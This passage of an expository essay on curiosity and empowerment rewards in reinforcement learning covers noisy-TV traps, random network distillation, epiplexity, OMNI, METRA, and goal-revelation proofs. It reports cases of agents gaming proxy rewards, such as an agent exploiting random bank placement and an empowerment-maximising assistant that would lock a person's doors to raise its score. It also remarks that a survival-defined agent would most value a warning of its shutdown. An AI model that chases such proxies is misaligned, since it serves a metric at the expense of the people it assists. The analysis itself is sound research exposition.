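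In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory, a scientist chooses the viability function, and the system's behaviour then determines which information serves it. Who benefits depends on the choice of system. Useful information helps keep a person alive if the system is a person, but if the system is an AI agent, it helps keep the agent running and may teach the agent's owner nothing. By this measure, the most valuable message an agent receives could be a warning that its owner is about to switch it off.

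In Heitzig and Potham's proposal, the designer provides a list of goals and a model of how people pursue them, but nobody has to specify which goal a person has. The AI system could also learn this. Heitzig and Potham mention replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely each goal is, and updating the weights from experience. As the system learned more, it would come closer to serving the person's actual purpose, as in Howard's theory, but it could also do more harm if it were wrong about what they want.

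A designer also has to decide how to combine the power of several people. Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to those who have least, which is a moral judgement that doesn't follow from counting bits. A parameter sets how much extra weight they get. When it is 2, taking away one person's only bit of power can't be justified by giving any amount more to three others who also start with one bit each.

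All of these measures depend on something outside the agent's own observations, whether utilities, a definition of survival or a list of goals. Heitzig and Potham describe a version without a separate list, in which every state of the world counts as a possible goal. It comes closest to the kind of intrinsic reward that Oudeyer and Kaplan had in mind, because the meaning of the states doesn't matter. But every string of digits on the hallway screen would then be a goal, and the keypad that sets the digits would give Ana 20 bits of power.

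## Do rewards for novelty favour noise and trivial variation?

Rewards that ignore meaning can still lead an agent to things people care about if its environment is well designed. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games, rewarding them only for their own prediction errors and not for the score. Agents that used Pathak and colleagues' action-related features still outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games. In Breakout, each brick the ball knocks out makes the pattern of the wall more complicated, so an agent seeking novelty has to keep the ball in play. If it runs out of lives, it returns to the original wall, which it has seen many times. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers guide players with new things to see, so novelty and progress often coincide.

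Outside games they can come apart, most obviously when the new thing is noise.

### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues also built a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained with only this reward never found it. Agents that also earned a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents learned to reach the reward in the far room with enough training.

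As with the biased coin, the agent can keep earning reward from this noisy TV forever. The remote control makes the problem worse because the agent can produce new noise at any moment. It also makes action-related features less effective at filtering out noise. Those features leave out moving leaves because the leaves don't show what the agent just did. But a change of channel shows that the agent pressed the button, so the features may include the screen.

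Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tried to remove randomness from the prediction problem in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They point out that a prediction can fail because the agent has seen few similar cases, the outcome is random, the model is too limited, or training failed to find the best version of it. Only the first of these means that the agent has found something new.

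In random network distillation, a network f with fixed random weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the reward:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers are arbitrary, but they are always the same for a given observation. The error in predicting them is large for observations unlike anything the agent has seen, and it shrinks as similar observations accumulate. If the agent keeps tossing a coin, the sight of heads and tails soon becomes familiar, and the reward for further tosses disappears even though the agent still can't predict how the coin will land.

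The method did well in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Agents that received both the method's reward and the game's points averaged a score of 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Similar agents rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation averaged 400. They ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the previous action at random moments, so an agent near a doorway could never predict which room it would be in next and kept earning rewards for its errors, as it would in front of a noisy TV.

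The hallway screen in Ana's building can show more than a million strings, compared with a coin's two faces, so she would rarely see the same one twice. Random network distillation can also fail when noise is this varied. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) gave agents in Super Mario Bros and Space Invaders an extra button that replaced the next frame with tiled photographs. Random network distillation and action-related features both proved vulnerable. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) explains that the second network may never learn to match the first on such varied pictures, so the agent may stay where it is.

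Random network distillation can also attract an agent to danger. Once the agents in Montezuma's Revenge had collected the points they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or moved between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stayed novel because they were hard to reach and so remained rare in the agents' experience.

### Errors that learning can reduce

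A better remedy is to reward only the errors that the agent can learn to avoid. An agent that always predicts 0.5 for the biased coin has an average squared error of 0.25, which learning can lower to 0.21 at best. Researchers call the removable 0.04 reducible or epistemic error, and the remaining 0.21 irreducible or aleatoric error. This remedy is difficult to apply because the agent observes only the total error.

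Mavor-Parker and colleagues had their agent predict both the next observation and how far off this prediction was likely to be. They subtracted the expected squared error from the actual one. In both games with the extra button, this agent did better than all the others they tested. But they can't guarantee that the subtraction removes only noise. The estimate of expected error may also be unreliable in places unlike those the agent has visited, which are the ones it is supposed to explore.

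They also found a naturally occurring trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through a maze and robs banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back. An agent with action-related features learned to drive in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither where the banks would appear nor when the dynamite would explode. It earned a high score because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car. When the researchers subtracted the expected error, the car explored more of the maze but scored worse. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a curious agent has explored, which weakens the Atari results as evidence that curiosity finds useful things.

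Jarrett and colleagues separate noise from novelty by rewarding an agent for what it can't explain even in hindsight. Suppose you bet that a die will land on six, and you lose. You couldn't have predicted the loss, but if you know the rules, it makes sense once you learn that the die landed on another number, so you don't need to bet again to understand the game. Their agent learns a summary of whatever was unpredictable about each outcome and uses it to try to reconstruct the outcome. The reward is the error that remains. To stop the summary from simply containing the outcome, they require it to be independent of the situation and the action. In Montezuma's Revenge with randomly repeated actions, the method explored better than any earlier one.

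Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the model's total error on everything the agent has observed so far. Ideally, they would reward the agent for how much each update reduces this total. Recomputing the total at every step would take far too long. But if we add up the reductions over a whole training run without discounting, most of the terms cancel, and each observation contributes only

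r = e(now) − e(after training)

Here e is the model's error on that observation, and the second term is the irreducible part of that error. This part isn't known in advance, so another network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors that remain just after each update.

Two older rewards approximate this one. If we assume that the final error is zero, we get the reward for raw prediction error. If we replace the final error with the error after a single update, we get a simple version of learning progress.

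To compare these rewards, Bhaskara and Wang built a grid of 900 cells, each of which shows the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In half of the cells the picture never changes, while the other half show a new random picture at every visit. After the agent had taken 35,000 steps, they measured its model's error on the cells with fixed pictures. They ran each method five times.

| Reward | Final error on the fixed pictures |
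|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the pictures | 6.84 |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, told the true amount of noise | 1.74 |

A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for raw error learned essentially nothing about the fixed pictures. It learned so little because it spent nearly all its time among the random ones. The agent rewarded for one-step improvement did much better, but still worse than one that walked at random. One reason may be that an update on a random picture can reduce the error on that picture, and so earn a reward, without helping with the next one.

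Curiosity-Critic did best because its critic only has to learn how hard a picture is to predict, which is easier than the model's task of learning what the picture looks like. By step 400, the critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the correct value. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time among the fixed pictures, compared with 43% for the random walk.

Random network distillation failed when given the pictures as input and did well when given the agent's position, but only someone who knew where the noise was could have chosen between them in advance. Curiosity-Critic doesn't need this help. However, it hasn't yet been tested on anything more complicated than this grid, where the random walk was a strong baseline because there were no walls in the way.

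### Structure that nobody needs

The agent ended up with an accurate memory of 450 meaningless pictures. The pictures were useful in the experiment because they gave it something to learn, but in a real building they would only be decoration.

What counts as noise also depends on the learner. Suppose a short program with a secret key generates the digits on the hallway screen. An observer with unlimited computing time could try every key and predict the digits perfectly, but to everyone else they look as random as coin tosses. Shannon's entropy doesn't reflect this difference, because it measures only the uncertainty about the key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that do.

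They ask for the shortest description of some data X by an observer with limited computing time T. The description has two parts, a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, and the bits needed to specify the actual data given those probabilities. Let P* be the program that minimises the total,

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

among all programs that run within time T, where |P| is the program's length in bits. Then

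epiplexity: S = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ]

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the structure the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to the observer. A thousand tosses of the biased coin have a time-bounded entropy of about 881 bits but very little epiplexity, because the program only has to include the bias. The digits generated from a secret key are also nearly all time-bounded entropy.

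Cellular automata show how far time-bounded entropy and epiplexity can differ. A cellular automaton is a row of black or white cells that all update at once, with a fixed rule setting each cell's new colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps under three equally short rules. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict it almost perfectly, so both measures were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was high and epiplexity negligible. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training went on, and epiplexity was high.

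We can roughly estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data and adding up how much worse each prediction during training was than the finished model's prediction would have been. If we measure error in bits, this is the same sum that Bhaskara and Wang derived for the Curiosity-Critic reward. An agent that maximised that reward would therefore look for observations with high epiplexity, at least by this estimate.

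Some evidence suggests that such observations are useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games written in two orders. One put the moves before the final position, which a model can work out by following the moves. The other put the final position first, so the model had to infer how the players might have reached it. The second order had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, models first trained on it were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Epiplexity was also higher for ordinary text than for a set of small images, where more than 99% of the information was random detail. This fits the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of other tasks than training on images.

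But Finzi and colleagues emphasise that epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content", and that the structure may be irrelevant to a particular task. If the hallway screen displayed rule 54 instead of random digits, an agent could spend a long time learning about it and its predictions would improve, but Ana still wouldn't know whether to take an umbrella. In the chess experiment, both the extra structure and the tests were about chess.

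High epiplexity doesn't guarantee a good understanding of the process being modelled. With moderate computing power, models of the cellular automaton rule 54 had to learn many shortcuts, probably by recognising patterns that travel along the row and how they collide. With enough power, a model that could work through the steps one at a time became the better choice, apparently because it had learned to apply the short rule, and epiplexity fell abruptly. Most people would say that this model understood the automaton better, although it contained less structure.

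### Fifteen tasks among a thousand

Some tasks are learnable but hardly differ from what the agent can already do. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Because the agent can improve at each new arrangement, a reward for learning progress could keep it doing this forever.

They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. They labelled 15 of the game's tasks, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, as interesting. They then added 90 boring tasks that repeat the interesting ones, such as collecting three or seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks, which the agent always failed by design.

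The agent received a reward for completing whatever task it was given, and the methods differed in how they chose the tasks. The first chose them at random. The second used learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate at a task. It counted falls as well as rises, so the agent would also practise skills it was losing. This method steers the agent away from the impossible tasks, where the success rate never changes, but not from the boring ones.

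The third method, OMNI, combined learning progress with the judgement of GPT-3, a large language model. The researchers described the game to GPT-3, listed the tasks the agent already did well, and asked which others would be interesting to learn next. If GPT-3 labelled a task boring, they multiplied that task's chance of selection by 0.001, then rescaled all the chances to add up to one.

| Method | Tasks learned, out of 105 possible | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Average success at interesting tasks |
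|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

These are medians over ten runs, and a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time. Choosing tasks by learning progress worked far better than choosing them at random, so it does solve the problem of impossible tasks. Agents trained with OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks than agents trained with learning progress, even though they rarely practised them, because an agent that can make a stone pickaxe, for example, has already had to collect plenty of wood.

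Zhang and colleagues then moved to a simulated kitchen, where the number of possible tasks is unlimited. GPT-4, a later model, invented the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks this way. It learned only two when tasks were randomly generated and selected by learning progress, and most of those random tasks were too hard. The researchers scored each method only on tasks it had tried, so the two counts come from different lists of tasks.

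GPT-3 learned what people find interesting from what people have written. OMNI therefore brings in human values from outside, which Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition of an intrinsic reward rules out. Zhang and colleagues do this deliberately, arguing that every formula for interestingness so far has led to absurd behaviour once an agent maximised it, and that people can recognise an interesting task even if they can't define one. If they are right, OMNI's success shows how much of what makes a task interesting was missing from learning progress and had to be supplied by a language model.

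The experiment in Crafter can show that the language model's judgments of what is interesting match the researchers' own, but not that those judgments are good. The researchers decided which tasks were boring, and GPT-3's labels mostly matched theirs. OMNI did almost as well as a version with an ideal judge that they built for comparison. Interesting tasks are also not always the useful ones. If someone needs ten planks to build a shed, the tenth is as useful as the first. In Crafter, players often have to repeat a simple task several times before they can attempt a harder one.

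Zhang and colleagues also expect their judge to fail if an agent is trained hard enough to score well with it. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In Crafter, GPT-3 only sorted a fixed list of tasks, so nothing in the system was learning to exploit its mistakes. A program that learned to write tasks GPT-3 would label interesting might eventually produce some that people would not find interesting. Zhang and colleagues suggest correcting the judge with regular feedback from people, which would bring in still more human judgement.

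### Skills that barely differ

A version of the silverware problem also arises in skill discovery. A robot that learns eight skills can earn at most 3 bits of reward for making them recognisable. It can earn all 3 bits while standing still if the skills are eight slightly different angles of one joint and the discriminator can tell them apart perfectly. Learning to run in eight directions would take much longer and earn no more reward.

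In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) trace the problem of trivial variation to the definition of mutual information. Mutual information is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of states but ignores how far apart the states are. They replace it with a Wasserstein distance. If we picture two probability distributions as piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, so it depends on how far each grain has to travel.

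This requires a way to measure the distance between two states. Comparing camera images pixel by pixel would be a poor choice, because a small change in lighting can alter every pixel. METRA instead uses the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to the other. A network φ learns to place states on a map so that states one step apart are never more than one unit apart. Each skill is a direction z on this map, and the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

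r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Suppose an agent in a long corridor has two skills, labelled +1 and −1, and φ is its position. If one skill moves one cell right and stops, and the other moves one cell left and stops, a discriminator can tell them apart with certainty, so the mutual information is one bit. If each skill walks 20 cells instead, the mutual information is still one bit, but METRA's total reward rises from 1 to 20.

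With this reward, simulated four-legged and humanoid robots learned to move around in a variety of ways using only camera images, which Park and colleagues believe no earlier method of this kind had achieved. The map has too few dimensions to represent everything, so it keeps what takes a robot longest to change, such as its location, and drops what the robot can change quickly, such as the exact position of a leg.

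Distance in steps is a better guide to importance than distinguishability alone, but it doesn't measure importance. Flipping a nearby light switch takes one step, while crossing an empty car park may take 500. METRA would use its map for the car park rather than the switch, even if someone in the room wanted the light on to read.

Even nontrivial skills may not include the one somebody needs. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what skills based on mutual information can and can't do. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. The achievable shares form a solid shape with flat sides and corners. If a reward depends only on the state, some policy at a corner is always best, and every corner is best for some reward. An agent prepared for any such task would therefore need a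 skill at every corner.

Suppose a robot in Ana's building can go to the kitchen or the library but can't stop in the hallway between them. Its possible behaviours are these three and mixtures of them:

| Policy | Kitchen | Library | Hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Stay in the library | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Walk back and forth | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The mutual information between skill and state is highest, at 0.9 bits, if the robot uses only the first two policies, half the time each. Including the third, walking back and forth, wouldn't raise it, because that policy is too close to the average of the other two. But if somebody later wants the robot to greet visitors in the hallway, walking back and forth is the best policy, and neither of the learned skills will do. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that maximising mutual information can miss such policies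 no matter how many skills the agent is allowed, because the extra skills are copies of those it already has.

They also proved a result in favour of these methods. Suppose the agent has not yet seen its task and may choose a starting distribution ρ over states. When the task arrives, it moves to a new distribution ρ*, at a total cost of

(best possible reward − reward under ρ*) + D_KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)

The agent picks the ρ* that minimises the sum of its regret, meaning the reward it misses, and a penalty for moving away from where it started. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that the average of the skills that maximise mutual information is the starting point with the lowest worst-case sum over all possible rewards for states. This worst-case sum equals the mutual information.

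For the robot, the best starting point is 45% kitchen, 45% library and 10% hallway, which keeps the penalty for adapting to any task to at most 0.9 bits. For greeting visitors, the penalty is at most 0.06 bits because, although the robot hasn't learned to walk back and forth, that behaviour is close to the average it starts from.

This result gives a mathematical justification for learning skills before a task is known, but it relies on the idealised assumption that the agent can move to the new distribution in one exact step, without collecting data or working out how to change its policy. It also concerns the worst case over all possible rewards. People care about only a tiny fraction of these rewards, and an agent that knew which ones could prepare for them better.

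### Where better statistics stop helping

An agent can practise and see whether an error shrinks, because that is a fact about its own model. Noise therefore has a statistical remedy, even if the existing methods are imperfect. The agent can also measure whether two skills differ by one step or by 20.

Suppose there are two locked cupboards in Ana's hallway, one containing her neighbour's heart medicine and the other a collection of old bus tickets. They are equally far away and equally hard to open, and their contents take the same number of bits to describe and the same effort to learn. Each of the statistical rewards above would be the same for either cupboard, and a more accurate estimate of noise or distance wouldn't change that. Even if the agent learned, by watching the neighbour, that he needs the medicine, fetching it would earn no more reward than fetching the tickets. A judge like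 the one in OMNI would probably choose the medicine, because people have written a great deal about why it matters.

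## Can a person's influence rise while their goals stay out of reach?

Proposals to train assistants on human empowerment assume that people with more influence over the world can get more of what they want. Heitzig and Potham objected that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) developed this objection into a set of proofs. They put empowerment and goal attainment on a common scale and found cases where empowerment is high but every goal is out of reach.

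### From attainment to empowerment

Suppose Ana has one of N possible goals, all equally likely, and her assistant doesn't know which. She acts for a fixed number of steps while an observer watches the whole course of events, ξ. Goal revelation is the mutual information between her goal G and ξ, or how many bits the observer learns about her goal on average. With four goals it can't exceed two bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that

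B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ 𝔈

B is a lower bound that depends on how well Ana can reach her goals, I(A → ξ) is the information she actually exerts through her actions A, and 𝔈 is her empowerment.

The first inequality holds because success gives a goal away. If Ana reaches her goal 90% of the time, an observer who guesses that she wanted whatever she got will be right at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain an observer with a given error rate can be. If c is Ana's average chance of success and h(c) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability c, then

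B = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) · log₂(N − 1)

With four goals and c = 0.9, the observer has at most 0.63 bits of uncertainty left, so Ana must have revealed at least 1.37 of the two bits. If c is no higher than the chance of guessing correctly at random, this minimum is zero. The argument holds only if no course of events satisfies two goals at once. In the paper, c comes from Heitzig and Potham's individual power, which combines a person's chances of reaching each possible goal, so more individual power means a higher minimum.

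The second inequality holds because Ana's goal can affect events only through her actions, so events can't carry more information about her goal than her actions put into them. I(A → ξ) is directed information, which counts only the influence of actions on what follows. Ordinary mutual information would be the wrong measure because it also counts her reactions to events. If a lamp flickered at random and Ana nodded whenever it came on, her nods would be correlated with the lamp without affecting it.

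The third inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum over every way Ana could behave, and her actual behaviour is one of them.

### Nine bits of useless switches

A high value at the top of this chain doesn't guarantee high values lower down. Suppose, adapting the paper's first counterexample, that Ana stands in a hallway of her building with doors to four rooms and a board of seven switches. She wants to be in one of the rooms and doesn't care about the switches. At each of three steps, she can try a door, flip a switch or wait. Once she enters a room, she stays there. Her assistant can either make the switches work and lock the doors, or open the doors and disable the switches.

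With the switches working, each step has eight distinguishable results, because she can flip any of the seven or change nothing. Three steps therefore give 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or nine bits. With the doors open, she can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never enter one, which gives 13 possible sequences, or 3.70 bits.

| | Switches work, doors locked | Doors open, switches disabled |
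|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of reaching her goal | 0% | 100% |

An assistant that maximises empowerment will lock the doors. Nothing then happens when Ana walks up to the door she wants, whichever it is, so an observer learns nothing about her goal. She could signal with the board, for example by flipping the third switch when she wants the third room. That would raise goal revelation to two bits, but the door would still be locked.

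The example would work with just two switches, since they allow 27 courses of events. Adding more switches or more steps widens the gap without limit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues think real environments are usually lopsided in this way, because human goals are few and coarse. For example, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust is.

### Swapped outcomes

An assistant that maximised goal revelation instead would open the doors, but this objective also has a counterexample. Suppose Ana wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability, from a machine with one button for each. Each button delivers its drink 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. The outcome reveals which drink she wanted only when a drink comes out, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

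Now someone swaps the wires, so the tea button delivers coffee and the coffee button delivers tea. If Ana keeps pressing the button for the drink she wants, her success rate falls from 90% to zero. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer from a cup of coffee that she wanted tea. The floor B, however, drops from 0.53 bits to zero.

As with the inverted forecast, Ana would be fine if she knew about the swap. But an assistant that maximises goal revelation gets the same reward whether it tells her, fixes the wiring or does neither. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of equally likely goals and any reassignment of the outcomes. No measure can guarantee that people get what they want unless it depends on which outcome belongs to which goal.

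They derived a second lower bound on goal revelation, which a company could calculate from its logs. It compares how often users reach the goal they pursue with how often they would if goals and outcomes were paired at random. With four goals, exactly one of which comes about in each session, a success rate of 80% gives a bound of 0.96 bits. But if users always ended up with one of the three goals they weren't pursuing, the bound would still be 0.42 bits. A company that monitored only this number could mistake consistent failure for some degree of control. They recommend the bound for monitoring, not as a reward, because a system rewarded on this measurement would corrupt it.

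### Does it help to measure what people actually do?

Effective empowerment, the measure from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, ignores options that people never use. A natural reply to the first counterexample is that nobody who wants to enter a room would play with the switches, so they shouldn't count. The exerted information I(A → ξ) also follows actual behaviour, and we can split it into two parts:

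I(A → ξ) = I(G; ξ) + I(A → ξ | G)

The first part is goal revelation. The second is the influence of anything in Ana's actions that her goal doesn't explain, such as exploring or pressing things at random.

If Ana always heads straight for her door, the reply works. With the doors locked, her actions change nothing, so both parts are zero. With the doors open, the first part is two bits and the second is zero, so an assistant that maximises exerted information would open them.

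But people who can't get what they want often start trying things. Suppose the doors are locked and Ana chooses at random among all 12 actions, which are four doors, seven switches and waiting. She then exerts 7.85 bits of influence over three steps, none of which concern her goal. With the doors open, her empowerment is 3.70 bits, and no behaviour could exceed that, so the assistant would again prefer to lock her out.

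The theorem linking effective empowerment to reward assumes that people choose at random when no action helps. Effective empowerment may rank the two arrangements differently from exerted information, because it pairs each action with a single future state. Over a long period, later flips gradually hide the effect of earlier ones. Measuring actual behaviour therefore avoids the first counterexample only if people still act purposefully when no action helps, or if the measure uses a state far enough in the future.

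This example doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states. The hallway has five possible locations for Ana and 128 switch patterns, which makes 640 states. Three steps at the board give her access to 64 of them, while the open doors give her access to five. The board would be better for someone equally likely to care about any of these states. Ana cares only about rooms, so the guarantee doesn't apply to her. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions of reward would need a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to want. To calculate it, the assistant would need information about what people want, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

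Effective empowerment does no better than goal revelation on the swapped drinks machine. If Ana wants tea half the time and always presses the button for the drink she wants, the mutual information between button and drink is 0.9 bits with either wiring. Spreading rewards evenly doesn't help, because tea and coffee are already equally likely goals. The theorem still holds because it assumes that people take the assistant's behavior into account when they choose their actions, so the person in the model would know about the swap and press the other button. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover someone who hasn't discovered the swap yet.

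### Fifty thousand random states

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed both counterexamples to go wrong, so they also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person chooses one of eight actions, which lead to five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome is a possible goal, and the person picks the action most likely to achieve their goal.

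The average state had 0.585 bits of empowerment. The person's behaviour revealed 0.497 bits about their goal, out of a possible 2.32, and the floor guaranteed 0.274. Most of the shortfall was due to chance, since different actions often led to the same outcome. A smaller part arose because two goals had the same best action in about a third of the states.

Of the 50 states in each environment, the same one scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. For goal revelation and the floor, the figure was 41.8%. Random picks would match only 2% of the time, so the measures are clearly related. When the top states differed, choosing the best state by one measure usually meant losing little on the other. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Agreement on the overall ranking of states fell as the number of actions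 and outcomes grew.

These environments suit empowerment unusually well because they contain no useless switches or swapped outcomes. Heitzig and Potham proved that when every outcome counts as a goal and the person always picks the best action, individual power with an exponent of 1 is at least as high as empowerment. In the simulation it averaged 1.23 bits. On the switchboard most outcomes aren't goals, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The random environments therefore show how the measures compare when nobody is searching for a high score. An assistant that can redesign the interface would be searching for one, and it might find something like the switchboard if that were available.

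All these numbers also depend on the list of possible goals. The formula for B has the same form as the standard measure of bits per selection for brain-computer interfaces, which translate brain activity into commands or speech. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) explains how this measure can mislead when the list is too short. Suppose a person wants to use 1,000 words equally often. One device recognises 50 of them perfectly, while another recognises all 1,000 but is right only half the time. Counting only supported words, the first device scores 5.64 bits and the second 3.98. But the first device can't express 95% of what the person wants to say, and the paper's correction for this lowers its score to 0.28 bits. An assistant with a short list of goals could likewise report that a person has nearly full control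 when most of what they want isn't on the list.

### Interfaces that learn from their users

Researchers have tested related rewards on real people. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to help people who control a computer or robot through unusual signals, such as eye movements or hand gestures. Nobody knows in advance what each signal should mean, and there may be no way to ask the user. They compared the problem to receiving instructions from aliens whose language and aims are unknown.

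Choosing the interface that gives the user's command x the most influence over the next state s′ doesn't ensure that the interface is easy to use. Given the current state s, this influence is I(x; s′ | s). As with the swapped drinks machine, randomly rearranging the keys on a keyboard makes it miserable to use without changing the score, because each key still types exactly one character.

Reddy and colleagues tried to solve this by assuming that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them. They added a second term, I(s; x), which is high when the situation largely determines what the user does. The sum is the reward:

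I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

The H(x) term matters because an interface could otherwise score well by frustrating people until they gave the same command every time.

The two terms partly cancel. Suppose a game shows a target that is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and has a key for each direction. A player who knows the keys always presses the correct one, so the first term is one bit. The second is zero, because the target already shows which key the player will press. A confused player presses keys at random, which makes the first term zero and the second one bit. The sum is one bit in both cases. Whenever the result shows which command the user gave, H(x | s, s′) is zero and confusion does not lower the score. The remedy can work only if some commands can't be clearly identified from the result, or if errors in the system's estimate of the score happen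 to help.

In practice the score matched users' success fairly well. The researchers first calculated it for about 540,000 time steps of existing recordings of people typing with their eyes, moving a simulated robot arm and playing the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander. Across five tasks, the average rank correlation between the score and the user's success was 0.43, and in every task the interface with the highest score was also the most successful.

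In one set of Lunar Lander recordings, the influence score at first had a strong negative correlation with players' real results. An assistant kept players from crashing by ignoring many of their commands, which reduced their influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the game. The correlation became positive when the researchers measured each command's influence on the end of the game. They found the problem by comparing the score with players' real results, but the method is supposed to work without those results. They acknowledge that a designer has to know whether users want to control the next moment or the final outcome.

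The researchers then trained interfaces with live users. Twelve people moved a cursor to a target with a mouse whose direction the system had rotated by an unknown angle. After every ten attempts, the system estimated the score and tried a new angle. In less than half an hour, people were reaching the targets faster than with random rotations, and the score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with their performance. A rotated mouse still gives every movement its own result, so calculating the score exactly would give little basis for preferring one angle to another. The estimated scores may have differed because confused users got stuck at the edge of the screen, where pushing further has no visible effect.

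The system usually settled on either the normal mouse or a 180-degree rotation, which sends the cursor in the opposite direction. Participants found the reversed mouse fairly easy, since they could do the opposite of what they normally did, and found rotations near 90 degrees hardest. The reward therefore steered the system away from confusing mappings but not from reversed ones, which the users corrected for themselves. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more strongly that the trained system improved over time (5.8, compared with 3.3 for random rotations). Their ratings of how much they "felt in control" rose only from 4.1 to 4.9, which wasn't statistically significant in so small a group.

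In a harder test, the first author played Lunar Lander with hand gestures that the system had to learn to interpret. After 200 games he could usually avoid crashing and occasionally landed. The final interface had no gesture that fired only the left thruster. This would have lowered its score on a measure of every possible manoeuvre, but the player didn't need that gesture to descend.

Similar problems arise when the machine sends the signals and a person has to interpret them. In *LIMIT*, Christie and Losey (2023) trained a system to guide people towards something hidden, such as a lost phone, using lights, sounds and air-filled cushions. The reward was the mutual information between the phone's location and the person's actions. They point out that the system might learn to show blue when the phone is on the right, while the person takes blue to mean left. The system would then get a perfect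 score even though the person walks away from the phone every time.

Christie and Losey's method relies on people to notice and adapt. In their study, 11 people tried all three kinds of signal (lights, sounds and cushions) and learned the correct answer after each attempt. With the lights, people guessed more accurately than they did under a rival method that had been given the users' goals. With the sounds and cushions, they weren't significantly more accurate, but they finished faster.

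Christie, Nemlekar and Losey (2024), in *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors*, added assumptions about what people expect from signals. One example is a self-driving car whose roof light shows how aggressively it drives. With mutual information alone, the car might learn to use full brightness for aggressive driving, half brightness for defensive driving and no light for anything in between. Their method favours signals that change in proportion to their meaning and use opposite extremes for opposite meanings. In a study with 15 people, adding these preferences improved performance, and participants preferred the resulting interfaces. These preferences rule out the jumbled code, but a light that brightens as the car becomes more aggressive satisfies them just as well as one that dims, so a driver who reads the light the wrong way round still has to find out by watching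 the car.

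## What assistants did when trained to increase a person's influence

An interface that learns what a gesture or a light means only passes signals between a person and a machine. Researchers have also trained assistants that move obstacles, cook or write code alongside the person. Calculating the person's empowerment exactly takes too long in most of these settings, so the assistants maximise an estimate of it, and the estimates differ a good deal between experiments.

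### Moving blocks and landing spacecraft

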